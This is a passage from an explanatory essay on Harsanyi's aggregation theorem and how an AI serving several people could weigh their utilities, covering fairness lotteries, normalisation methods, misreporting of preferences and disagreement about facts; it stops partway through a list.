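Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without assuming that utility differences measure wellbeing differences, since they think that would beg the question. They start with an observer who is already a classical utilitarian and ranks outcomes without risk by total wellbeing, measured in some way that doesn't involve gambles. They also assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is.

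1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities.
2. For outcomes without risk, it also follows total wellbeing. Two outcomes with the same total wellbeing must therefore have the same weighted sum of utilities.
3. The square-root example fails this test. Wellbeing levels of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (36, 64) all add up to 100. The utilities are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 8). The first two pairs have the same weighted sum only if the weights are equal, and with weights of 1 the sums are 10, 10 and 14.
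4. Other curved relations fail too. If wellbeing varies continuously and each person's can change without the others', every utility function must be a straight-line function of that person's wellbeing.
5. Any other ranking that meets Harsanyi's conditions is a weighted sum of utilities, and is therefore a weighted sum of wellbeing as well.

The theorem's conclusion is *weighted* utilitarianism, which allows Alice's wellbeing to count twice as much as Bob's. No classical utilitarian would accept this, and Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge it as a weakness. Greaves treats the weights as a separate objection to Harsanyi and concedes the objection.

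The result depends mostly on the added premise. If Alice and Bob really are as cautious as the square root implies, both would choose a certain 36 each over a toss that gives both of them 100 or both of them nothing, because the certain 36 has a utility of 6 and the toss has a utility of 5. A utilitarian who maximises expected total wellbeing would prefer the toss, because its expected total is 100, compared with 72 for the certain option. She violates unanimity, so the premise rules her out.

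Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian theorist who would dismiss the premise as irrelevant to the doctrine. But someone who thinks wellbeing is what matters, and that people are often too timid about risking it, has a reason to dismiss it. The paper shows that Harsanyi's theorem bears on utilitarianism, but not that anyone must accept Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that critics have attacked both the expected-utility conditions for society and unanimity over lotteries.

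### Diamond's coin

Diamond (1967) was the first to object to using expected utility for society, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a two-page comment on Harsanyi's article. Epstein and Segal (1992) restate his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and must choose between giving it to A and tossing a fair coin to decide whether A or B gets it. A and B are identical. If they count equally, giving the good to A is as good as giving it to B. By the independence condition, a toss between two equally good options is as good as either, so the government has no reason to prefer the toss. Many people think it does have a reason, because the toss gives both people a chance.

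A court has taken the same view. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because people with equal rights deserve an equal footing and partly because a lot guards against "partiality and oppression".

An AI that maximises a weighted sum can act on the judge's second reason, since preventing favouritism has good results. It can also toss a coin to break ties. But it will not accept a lower sum for the sake of the toss itself. If Alice's utility for the good is one per cent higher than Bob's and their weights are equal, the AI gives it to her every time.

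Harsanyi replied that an artificial lottery adds nothing, because people's genes and life histories are already matters of chance. He asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". In one of his examples, a government could use genetic engineering to reassign everyone's genes at random, but hardly anyone would think this morally better than leaving their genes alone.

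Epstein and Segal also list the philosopher John Broome among those who dispute the case for random selection, and cite him for a theory of fairness based on more than people's welfare. If fairness matters in its own right, the theorem's defenders can also reply by describing the outcomes more fully. For Bob, losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance. If the first is worth 0 to him and the second −0.2, giving the good to Alice outright scores 0.8 and the toss scores 1. A robot with equal weights then prefers the toss and still satisfies independence.

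This reply makes the theorem harder to apply. The AI now has to rank lotteries over outcomes such as "Bob loses a fair toss", including one in which that outcome is certain, and it is unclear how such a toss could be fair. Also, if we redescribe outcomes whenever independence looks wrong, independence rules out little. *Social welfare functions and fairness* takes a related approach in which society ranks the allocation procedures themselves. Social welfare is again a weighted sum of individual utilities, but these utilities need not be linear in the procedures' probabilities, so the sum may avoid Diamond's criticism.

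### Giving up independence

Epstein and Segal instead accept Diamond's verdict and drop independence for society. Individuals still maximise expected utility, and society still respects unanimity. They add two conditions to replace independence:

- *Mixture symmetry.* If society is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between a one-third chance of the first (otherwise the second) and a two-thirds chance. The same goes for any other pair of mirrored odds.
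- *Randomisation preference.* If society is indifferent between two lotteries, but someone prefers the first and someone else the second, an even toss between them is better than either.

They prove that social welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, built from their squares and products. In a simple version for two people, with expected utilities x and y, it is

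W = λ(x² + y²) + 2xy,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1 the formula would become (x + y)², which ranks policies as the plain sum does. With λ = ½, giving the good to Alice scores 0.5, an even toss scores 0.75, and a toss that favours either person two to one scores about 0.72. An AI with this objective would hold the even toss even if the delay spoiled 18 per cent of the good's value.

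The quadratic rule also needs more information than a weighted sum does. Adding a constant to all of Alice's utilities never changes which option has the larger sum, but it can change which has the larger product. The AI therefore needs a meaningful zero for each person's scale as well as a common unit.

Another problem arises when the AI makes a series of decisions. A standard objection to Diamond is that if tossing a coin was fairer than simply giving the good to one person, tossing it again will be fairer after the first toss, so the AI will never hand over the good. Epstein and Segal answer that once Alice has won, she and Bob no longer have equal claims. To behave consistently, the AI must change its objective to take account of chances that people had and lost.

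They illustrate this with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units together are worth 3. Society maximises the product of the two expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7. If person 1 wins the toss, the utilities under this plan are 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser would yield 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a society that applied the same rule again after the toss would abandon its plan.

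To stick to the original plan, society must replace the product u₁u₂ with u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which gives the plan a score of 172 and the revision 156. The added terms favour the winner because the loser has already had a fair chance. An AI using this rule would have to record every lottery it had run, and would give people less weight for having lost one.

The AI would also need to know when the record begins. Epstein and Segal answer Harsanyi's example about genes by saying that nature has already tossed the coin, so a second toss is no improvement. But in another of their examples, two people differ only in eye colour and one must go to war. If the chance that determined eye colour counts as the toss, a rule that always drafts the green-eyed person may be acceptable; otherwise, the army should draw lots. Their model does not specify when the record begins or what weights people have then,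 so the AI's designers would have to decide both.

Some of these drawbacks are smaller for an AI whose principals choose its whole policy in advance, because the AI never has to reconsider it. But the principals must still agree that someone who lost last year's toss has a weaker claim this year.

### Winning and losing together

Diamond's example concerns people's chances. Someone may also care about equality in what people end up with, and dropping independence does not help with that. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Alice or Bob wins a prize. In a second case, the coin decides whether both win or both lose. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Each person has an even chance of winning in either case, so if they care only about their own prize, Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the two cases. By unanimity, society must be indifferent too, even though only the second case always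 leaves them equal.

The table shows how these two lotteries and an outright gift to Alice score under three rules. The third rule is the egalitarian one from the previous section, which subtracts the gap between the utilities from their sum and averages the result over the possible outcomes.

| Policy | Sum of expected utilities | Epstein and Segal's rule, λ = ½ | Expected sum minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
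| Alice wins for certain | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A coin decides which one wins | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A coin decides whether both win or both lose | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Epstein and Segal's rule favors equal chances, but it ranks the two lotteries equally because it depends only on each person's expected utility. The egalitarian rule does rank one above the other, but it does not address Diamond's concern for equal chances, since a coin toss for a single prize always ends in inequality.

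It is not even clear which lottery is better. *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle* (Al-Najjar and Pomatto, 2018) discusses a similar choice for a large population. Under one policy, everyone gets a good result or everyone gets a bad one, with equal probability. Under the other, each person has an independent 50 per cent chance of a good result. The first guarantees equality but carries a 50 per cent risk that everyone does badly. A government may prefer the second because it can predict that about half the people will do well.

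Al-Najjar and Pomatto trace the weighted sum's indifference to the unanimity condition. They keep that condition only for lotteries in which people's risks are independent. They also require that when one group gets its best outcomes and everyone else gets their worst, society's ranking depends only on the size of the group. The resulting rule takes the expected value of φ(m), where m is the population's average utility in each possible outcome and φ is some increasing function. When nothing is uncertain, φ doesn't change the ranking, so society ranks outcomes as a utilitarian would.

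If φ is the square root, the policy with a shared fate scores ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5, and the policy with separate risks scores the square root of one half, about 0.71. If φ is the square, the scores are 0.5 and 0.25, so the order reverses. Either choice will sometimes conflict with unanimity. With the square root, society would choose separate 50 per cent chances of a good result over a shared 70 per cent chance, although every person would prefer the 70 per cent.

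In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) also worry that analysis built on Harsanyi's theorem can overlook distribution. In response, they develop a form of utilitarianism for social choice functions, which are rules for selecting an option.

Harsanyi's defenders have a simpler answer if people care about equality. If Alice and Bob are friends who would hate to see one of them win and the other lose, neither is indifferent between the two lotteries, and a weighted sum of their utilities will favour the lottery in which they win or lose together. This answer works only if the AI counts people's preferences about what happens to each other, and some of those preferences are vicious.

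### Sadism, envy and gifts

Suppose Alice dislikes Bob so much that her utility is her own comfort minus twice his, while Bob cares only about his own comfort. If a is Alice's comfort and b is Bob's, an AI that weights their utilities equally maximises (a − 2b) + b = a − b, so it can raise the total by making Bob suffer.

Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and other antisocial preferences from the sum, because he thought goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. The economist Ng would exclude more. He argues that social evaluation should ignore any concern for other people, whether malicious or altruistic, that makes a person's preferences differ from that person's own welfare.

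The theorem still applies after this filtering, because its proof works for any preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, wherever they came from. The AI's designers could replace each person's preferences with a filtered version that meets these conditions. If the AI also meets them and respects unanimity among the filtered preferences, its objective must be a weighted sum of the filtered utilities.

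But the unanimity condition loses some of its appeal, because the AI may now act against what everybody actually wants. Two examples show how different the cases can be:

- Alice and Bob detest each other, and each has a utility equal to their own comfort minus twice the other's. The AI can make both comfortable, with a level of 1 each, or leave both at 0. Comfort for both gives each of them 1 − 2 = −1, so both would rather go without. An AI that excludes malice makes them comfortable anyway.
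- Bob is Alice's son, and she values his comfort three times as much as her own. She wants to give up 2 units of comfort so that he can gain 1, and he is happy to accept. An AI that ignores altruism as well as malice sees a net loss of 1 and refuses to carry out the gift.

Few people would object to the AI's choice for the two enemies. The refused gift is harder to defend, and it is a reason not to extend Harsanyi's exclusion to altruism, at least where the giver sacrifices something of her own. But including altruism also has a drawback, because people with many devoted friends then count for more than people with none.

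The AI may not be able to tell from choices alone which preferences to exclude. Alice may object to Bob getting the whole cake because she envies him or because she thinks it unfair, and she might choose identically either way. An AI that mistook her sense of fairness for envy would discard the preference that lets the weighted sum favour a shared fate. There may also be no definite answer to what Alice would choose if she felt no envy. Her filtered preferences would then be incomplete, and the theorem would apply only in the weaker forms worked out by Danan and colleagues and by Kurata and Nakamura.

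### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that even well-filtered preferences are the wrong target for an AI. They think Harsanyi's theorem, which alignment researchers often cite as a reason for aggregating preferences, best fits "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own life. Developers may be collecting something else. In one of the paper's examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may be a fair guide to the users' immediate enjoyment, but not to what they would think right after considering the law and the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

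On their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons. Preferences are therefore evidence about those values, norms and reasons, and satisfying preferences should not be the AI's ultimate goal. An AI should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

They also argue that working out and satisfying humanity's combined preferences is computationally intractable, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner has an incentive to build one. They reject one of Harsanyi's premises directly by denying that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. The theorem remains valid, but it doesn't constrain an AI that was never meant to satisfy its premises.

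Even an AI that follows norms must sometimes trade one person's interests off against another's. Alice and Bob's robot can obey every kitchen rule and still have to decide who gets the cake. If they have utility functions and agree on the probabilities, any Pareto-optimal policy that the norms lead to will also maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, even if nobody discussed weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect agreeing on norms to be far easier than agreeing on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences, and they could answer that the parties need to agree only on the norms. That is plausible for broad prohibitions, such as a ban on harming bystanders, which leave most decisions open. But a norm detailed enough to divide the cake may be as hard to agree on as the weights.

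When people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow norms they would hypothetically accept, or that each party run its own system if this does others little harm. They recognise that disagreement is more dangerous when the systems seriously harm outsiders. Separate systems also don't help a couple who own one robot, and a hypothetical agreement would still have to specify how much each person's interests count.

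## How can the weights be set without a common unit of utility?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, and equal weights mean nothing until people's utilities share a scale. Doubling all of Bob's utilities has the same effect as doubling his weight, since w · (2u) = (2w) · u, so choosing a scale for each person is equivalent to choosing a weight. The usual approach is to adopt a *normalisation*, a rule that puts different people's utility functions on a common scale, and then add the results with equal weights.

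This decision is easy to make without noticing. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) fits a utility function to each person's comparisons of possible results of a transplant policy, with one coefficient for each goal. Rescaling the coefficients changes nobody's ranking, so the paper fixes the scale by making them add up to 1 or, where that is more convenient, by making their squares add up to 1. The two conventions are equivalent for one person, but they would give people different weights in a sum. If Alice cares about one goal and Bob cares equally about two, Bob's coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5 under the first convention and about 0.71 and 0.71 under the second, while Alice's stay at 1 and 0. The second convention would therefore give Bob 41 per cent more weight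 than the first.

### Can anyone compare two people's utilities?

Many economists have doubted that a normalisation could be based on any fact. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that two people seem to have no "outside thing" that both could measure to learn how their units of utility are related. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes this remark and one the economist Kenneth Arrow made about utilities: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." The paper reports a broad consensus that any such comparison needs a value judgement from outside economic theory.

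One reply is that people make these comparisons constantly. A parent with one plaster and two crying children usually knows which child needs it more. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, also starts from the observation that we often seem able to compare how strongly people want things. A sceptic can answer that the parent is judging from blood and tears, which aren't part of a utility function built from choices among gambles.

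Rough comparisons may also be useful. Amartya Sen discussed whether Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome could outweigh the losses of all the other Romans, which we can answer without exact weights. If we know only that each person's weight lies within some range, we can still rank two policies whenever the ranking is the same for every set of weights in those ranges. We would need a further rule only when the ranking changes with the weights chosen.

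People can adopt a normalisation without claiming that it measures how strongly anyone feels. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that someone might choose one because it is fair, even knowing that some people have stronger preferences than others, or because there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger and the parties need some way to agree. Most of their article is about how a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories, but the same mathematics applies to weighing people's preferences.

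### From worst to best

The best-known normalisation gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1. The AI then maximises

U(x) = Σ (u_i(x) − min u_i) / (max u_i − min u_i),

where the sum runs over people. Economists call this *relative utilitarianism*, after Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*. Its appeal is that moving anyone from their worst option to their best counts exactly as much as doing so for anyone else.

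Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the equal weights by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. Under this condition, society must be indifferent between two lotteries if Alice prefers one, Bob prefers the other equally strongly, and everyone else is indifferent. If Alice gains d and Bob loses d, then w_A · d = w_B · d, so the weights are equal. But this leads to relative utilitarianism only if we measure the strength of a person's preference as a fraction of the distance between their worst and best options, and that choice of measure needs to be justified.

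Dhillon and Mertens argue from Arrow's theorem instead. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a social ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The social ranking must be complete and transitive, it must follow unanimous preferences, and no one person may dictate it. The last condition is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which a choice from a menu of options may not depend on anyone's preferences about options outside the menu. Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow also assumed *menu independence*, under which removing some options must not change the ranking of the rest.

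Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but the same conflict arises with utility functions without a common scale. Suppose Alice's utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0 and 0.9, and Bob's are 0, 1 and 0.9.

1. Consider x and y alone. Alice prefers x and Bob prefers y. With only two options, each person has a better one and a worse one, and there is nothing else on the menu by which to judge how far apart they are. An AI that treats people and options impartially must be indifferent.
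2. The same holds for x and z, and for y and z, because Alice and Bob disagree about each pair.
3. By menu independence, the AI is still indifferent when all three options are available. It must then also be indifferent between z and a coin toss between x and y.
4. But Alice and Bob both expect 0.5 from the toss and 0.9 from z, so the AI violates unanimity.

The AI needs to know that z is nearly as good as x for Alice and nearly as good as y for Bob, and it can learn this only by looking at a third option. Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, mainly by letting the social ranking respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. They show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets their weakened version of Arrow's conditions.

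### Which options set the ends of the scale?

"Best" and "worst" could refer to the options currently available or to every option that might arise. Peitler and Schlag derive both versions. They require society's preferences to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, to respect unanimity in its strong form and to ignore people's names. They call an option *comparable* to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, so nobody ranks it above their best option in the set or below their worst.

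- If the planner ignores preferences about options off the menu, and removing comparable options from the menu never changes the ranking of the rest, the planner must add up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 on the menu.
- If the menu itself makes no difference, and preferences about comparable options off the menu make none either, the planner must add up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 on all possible options.

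Their proofs need at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also meet the conditions.

For two people, the proof of the first result goes roughly as follows. Suppose one option is best for Alice and worst for Bob, and another is the reverse. Swapping the two people has the same effect as swapping the two options, so an impartial planner is indifferent between the options. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner maximises a weighted sum of utilities, and if each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, this indifference makes the weights equal. If the real options are then added and none of them extends either person's scale, the planner remains indifferent between the first two options, so the weights stay equal. The first two options can then be removed, and need not even exist, because the planner must not take account of preferences about unavailable options.

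The two versions can rank the same options in opposite order. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce, someone must choose between x and y for five children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two options count, x is the best option for four children and the worst for one, so it wins by 4 to 1. If we also count the possibility that any of the four might have been the one to die, the loss of one toy becomes a tiny part of the scale. If 1,000 toys is then worth 0.999, y wins by 4.996 to 4.

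This happens because scaling from 0 to 1 amounts to a majority vote when there are only two options. It can therefore produce cycles, the best-known defect of majority voting. Suppose three people rank three options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method of the kind they study, including division by the standard deviation, leads to such cycles if it rescales people's utilities for each decision.

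Peitler and Schlag accept that neither version suits every case. They recommend scaling on all possible options for public policy, because a government often decides on one measure after another and should be consistent. For bargaining, they recommend scaling on the menu, restricted to options that leave nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement. This restriction provides the guarantee that one of Mennen's critics wanted. They warn that a planner who can choose the relevant options anew for each decision could justify almost anything.

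An AI whose principals choose its whole policy in advance faces only one menu, the set of all policies, so it avoids the cycles. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, scales each utility function by the gap between the highest and lowest expected utility that any policy would give. The lowest can come from a policy nobody is considering, and still change the decision. Suppose Alice and Bob's robot could burn the house down, and that on the scale where no cake is worth 0 and a whole cake 30, a fire is worth −70 to Alice and −270 to Bob. Alice's range is 100 and Bob's is 300. Giving her the whole cake scores 30/100 = 0.3, and splitting it scores 20/100 + 20/300, or about 0.27. The robot gives Alice the whole cake because Bob is more afraid of fire. One reader of the post objected to letting behaviour depend on such remote possibilities.

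### Dividing by the standard deviation

The range depends only on a person's two extreme options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which depends on all of them:

U(x) = Σ u_i(x) / σ_i, where σ_i² is the average of (u_i(y) − mean u_i)² over all options y.

They call the aim "equal say", and use two types of preference to show the fault they see in scaling by the range. Suppose there are 100 policies. Alice cares only whether a policy breaks a certain rule, and she values half of them at 1 and half at 0. Bob finds one policy wonderful, at 1, and one terrible, at 0, and values the other 98 at close to 0.5. If both use a scale from 0 to 1, Alice can overrule Bob in nearly every decision that involves her rule. Dividing each person's values by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Alice and about 0.07 for Bob, gives Bob about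 seven times Alice's weight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' first general argument for dividing by the standard deviation is geometric. They treat a utility function as a point with one coordinate for each option. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and no influence on the choice. For anyone else, the straight-line distance to the nearest point of indifference is proportional to the standard deviation, so dividing by it puts everyone equally far from having no influence. But if we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same reasoning supports the scale from 0 to 1. They admit that straight-line distance is not obviously correct here.

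Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we do not yet know what anyone else wants, and we give one person a tiny amount of extra weight. This will occasionally change the decision in that person's favour. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation is the only normalisation that makes the expected gain from this extra weight the same for everyone, when the gain is measured on the normalised scale. If we count only how often the decision changes, we should instead equalise the average difference in utility between two options.

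The methods can disagree, as when Alice and Bob's AI is planning a day out and the options are the opera, a lake, a forest and staying at home. Alice's utilities for these are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0 respectively, and Bob's are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The opera beats the lake if 0.9 times Alice's weight is more than Bob's, so her weight must be at least 11 per cent greater than his.

| What the rule makes equal | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Opera | Lake |
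|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | **1.10** |
| Standard deviation | 2.38 | 2 | **2.38** | 2.24 |
| Average difference between two options | 1.94 | 1.5 | **1.94** | 1.69 |
| Mean minus worst | 3.64 | 2 | **3.64** | 2.36 |
| Best minus mean | 1.38 | 2 | 1.38 | **2.14** |

Sen proposed a rule equivalent to the one in the fourth row, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli proposed the one in the fifth. Both wanted to show that the scale from 0 to 1 is only one of several rules that could be considered fair. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues dismiss both rules because the rules treat opposite preferences differently. For example, if Alice's tastes were exactly reversed, her weight under the fourth rule would fall from 3.64 to 1.38.

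That leaves the range and measures of spread, but spread has the serious defect of changing when an option is duplicated. Suppose the opera is on twice, and neither Alice nor Bob cares which performance they see. Listing both performances gives Alice two options worth 1 and raises her standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.47. The opera then scores 2.11 and the lake 2.25, so the AI chooses the lake because Alice's favourite outing is available twice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* examines the five methods in the table, and only the scale from 0 to 1 is unaffected by duplicates. The post concludes that this method, which it calls the dumbest, has the best formal properties.

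Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight each option by a prior probability instead of counting all options equally, so two performances of the same opera could together get the weight of one option. But somebody has to supply these probabilities, and everyone's standard deviation depends on them. In favour of the standard deviation, a commenter on the post notes that an AI can estimate it from a random sample of policies, whereas the full set is usually far too large to search for the best and worst ones.

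### A common good as the unit

Another approach is to find the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa missed. If everyone values money, the AI could divide each person's utilities by the utility that person gets from one more dollar, so that a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. These weights depend on trade-offs people really face, and remote disasters hardly affect them.

Setting the weights so that an extra dollar counts equally for everyone also favours the rich. If each person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, an extra dollar adds a tenth as much utility for someone with $100,000 as for someone with $10,000, so the richer person gets ten times the weight. Someone who hardly cares about money gets an enormous weight. The commenter who suggested the idea under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* noticed this last problem and proposed using a small fraction of everything a person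 owns instead of a dollar.

In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist can either charge students $20 and adults $35 or charge everyone $30. Measured in money, consumers do better under the single price, gaining $82,500 in total instead of $71,250. But the single price lowers students' gain from 25 per cent of the most they could get to about 6 per cent, and raises adults' gain only from 25 to 33 per cent. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism prefers the separate prices.

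Which good the AI measures in also matters. Suppose one bottle of wine is worth three loaves of bread to Alice, and one loaf is worth two bottles to Bob. The AI can give Alice a bottle or Bob two loaves. Alice would gain more if the AI measures in bread (3 loaves to Bob's 2), but Bob would gain more if it measures in wine (4 bottles to Alice's 1). Peitler and Schlag use a case like this to prove that a sum measured in one good depends on which good we pick.

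Caradonna and Raines generalise the idea of a common good. Their unit can be any change to an outcome that comes in amounts, such as adding t loaves or moving some probability from a bad prize to a good one. A utility function is measured in that unit if adding t units always raises the function by t. People's utilities are comparable if they share such a unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner must then maximise the unweighted sum of their utilities if the planner relies only on differences in utility, treats people alike and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions.

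This answers Luce and Raiffa, but usually there are many possible units, and each gives different weights. Suppose Alice and Bob will both receive the same sum of money, £0, £50 or £100. Alice's utilities for these sums are 0, 0.5 and 1. Bob is more cautious, and his are 0, 0.8 and 1. The AI can give them £50 each for certain, or a 65 per cent chance of £100 each and otherwise nothing. Under each unit below, a person's weight is 1 divided by what the shift is worth to them.

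| Unit: shifting probability | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | £50 for certain | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from £0 to £100 | 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| from £0 to £50 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| from £50 to £100 | 2 | 5 | 5.00 | 4.55 |

The first unit gives relative utilitarianism, which is one choice among many. Other units lead to maximising the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, which is the same as maximising their product. Caradonna and Raines show that if the group's preferences are varied enough, sums, products and mixtures of the two are the only possibilities. They say that choosing among the units requires further economic or moral considerations, so the value judgement that the sceptics described is still needed.

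A common unit of utility must be something everyone would welcome more of, so none exists if some outcome leaves no possible change that everyone would welcome. Two people who want exactly opposite things therefore never have a common unit, even though an AI most needs weights in conflicts like theirs.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi first described his own way of comparing people in 1953. In it, an observer must choose a policy for society knowing that she has an equal chance of being any of its members, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. If she maximises expected utility, she will choose the policy with the highest average utility across all members.

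Equal chances alone do not produce equal weights. When the observer imagines being Alice for certain, the observer should rank lotteries as Alice does, so the observer's utility for being Alice under policy x must have the form a_A · u_A(x) + b_A, with a_A positive. The same goes for Bob. The observer's expected utility is therefore (1/n) Σ a_i · u_i(x) plus a constant, and the numbers a_i are again weights.

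The weights come from the observer's comparisons between lives. Suppose she compares two gambles, each with even odds. In the first, she becomes either Alice with the cake or Bob without it. In the second, she becomes either Alice without the cake or Bob with it. If she prefers the second because Bob has not eaten since yesterday, she is giving his gain more weight. This is close to how people make such judgements in ordinary life, and it lets her use evidence, such as hunger, that the other methods leave out.

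But two observers may disagree about whether it is better to be Alice with the cake or Bob with it. Harsanyi thought they would agree if they knew enough, because the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences. Critics reply that two people could know everything about how Alice and Bob came to have their tastes and still disagree about whose life they would rather have. An AI in the observer's position would need to rank lives in this way, and its designers would have to decide whose ranking it should use.

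### Claiming a larger weight

Every method that calculates weights from people's reported utilities gives them a reason to lie. With a scale from 0 to 1, people can raise their weight by denying that they care about extremes that are not at stake. In the example of the fire, Bob loses the cake because he reports how much he fears a fire. If he claims that a fire would be no worse than going without cake, his reported range falls from 300 to 30 and his weight rises tenfold. Giving him the whole cake then scores 1 and splitting it scores about 0.87, so he gets the whole cake.

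Alice can do the same. If both lie, their weights are equal again and the robot splits the cake, but it now believes that neither of them minds a fire. Suppose it could bake a cake for each of them in a faulty oven that has a 30 per cent chance of burning the house down. On the reported scale, using the oven is worth 0.7 to each of them and half a cake is worth only 0.67, so the robot uses the oven.

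People can still gain by lying when their utilities are divided by the standard deviation. In the example of the day out, the AI chooses the opera, which is worth nothing to Bob. If he pretends to dislike the forest as much as staying at home, his standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.43, and the lake beats the opera by 2.55 to 2.38. The lie doesn't hurt Bob, because the AI wasn't going to choose the forest anyway. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no rule of this type is immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator. According to the paper, Cotton-Barratt showed that dividing by the standard deviation offers some protection when people don't know what the others want.

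Shared goods may be divided fairly even when people misreport their preferences. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel analyses a game in which people divide several goods by relative utilitarianism, and each may report any utility function that rises with more goods and is not risk-seeking. Sobel compares the results with a market in which everyone has the same income and buys according to their true preferences. With a technical constraint, the division this market would produce is also an equilibrium of the game, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own report. Under further conditions, these are the only equilibria in which people do not randomise. But even if the goods are divided fairly, an AI that reuses the reported utilities for other decisions, such as whether to light the faulty oven, will still be acting on false reports.

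## What happens when people disagree about the facts?

So far, Alice and Bob have agreed on how likely each outcome is under each policy, but parties who share an AI often won't. *New paper* (2017), the announcement of Critch's result by MIRI, where he then worked, points out that AI developers hold widely different beliefs about how hard it is to align an advanced system. Two developers could want the same future and still disagree about which policy their jointly owned system should follow.

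Critch asked what a Pareto-optimal policy looks like when people hold different beliefs, and he developed the answer over three papers, the later ones with Russell and Desai. The weights, which are fixed in Harsanyi's sum, have to change in this case as the AI observes the world.

### A bet on the colour of the cake

Alice and Bob's robot will see the cake before dividing it. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares what colour it is. As before, half a cake is worth 20 to each of them, and a whole cake is worth 30.

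Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 · 30 + 0.1 · 0 = 27 from this policy, and Bob, who is 90% sure the cake is green, also expects 27. Splitting the cake is worth 20 to each, so both prefer the policy.

When Alice and Bob both thought red and green equally likely, the same policy was worth 15 to each. It looks better now because each expects to win. Each therefore expects 7 more than a split would give, but only until the robot looks at the cake. Whatever the colour, one person will then get 30 and the other nothing, for a total of 30, while a split would give them 40 between them.

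A mild disagreement would not make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet. The bet is worth 30p to someone who assigns probability p to their own colour, so it beats an even split, which is worth 20, only if p is above two thirds. If Alice and Bob were each 60 per cent sure of their own colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each and both would rather split.

### Why no fixed weights produce the bet

Consider a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus 1 − r times Bob's, with the same r whatever it sees. The colour makes no difference to anyone's enjoyment, so the cut-offs found earlier, one third and two thirds, apply to a red cake and a green one alike. Critch and Russell go through the possible values of r:

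- If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0.
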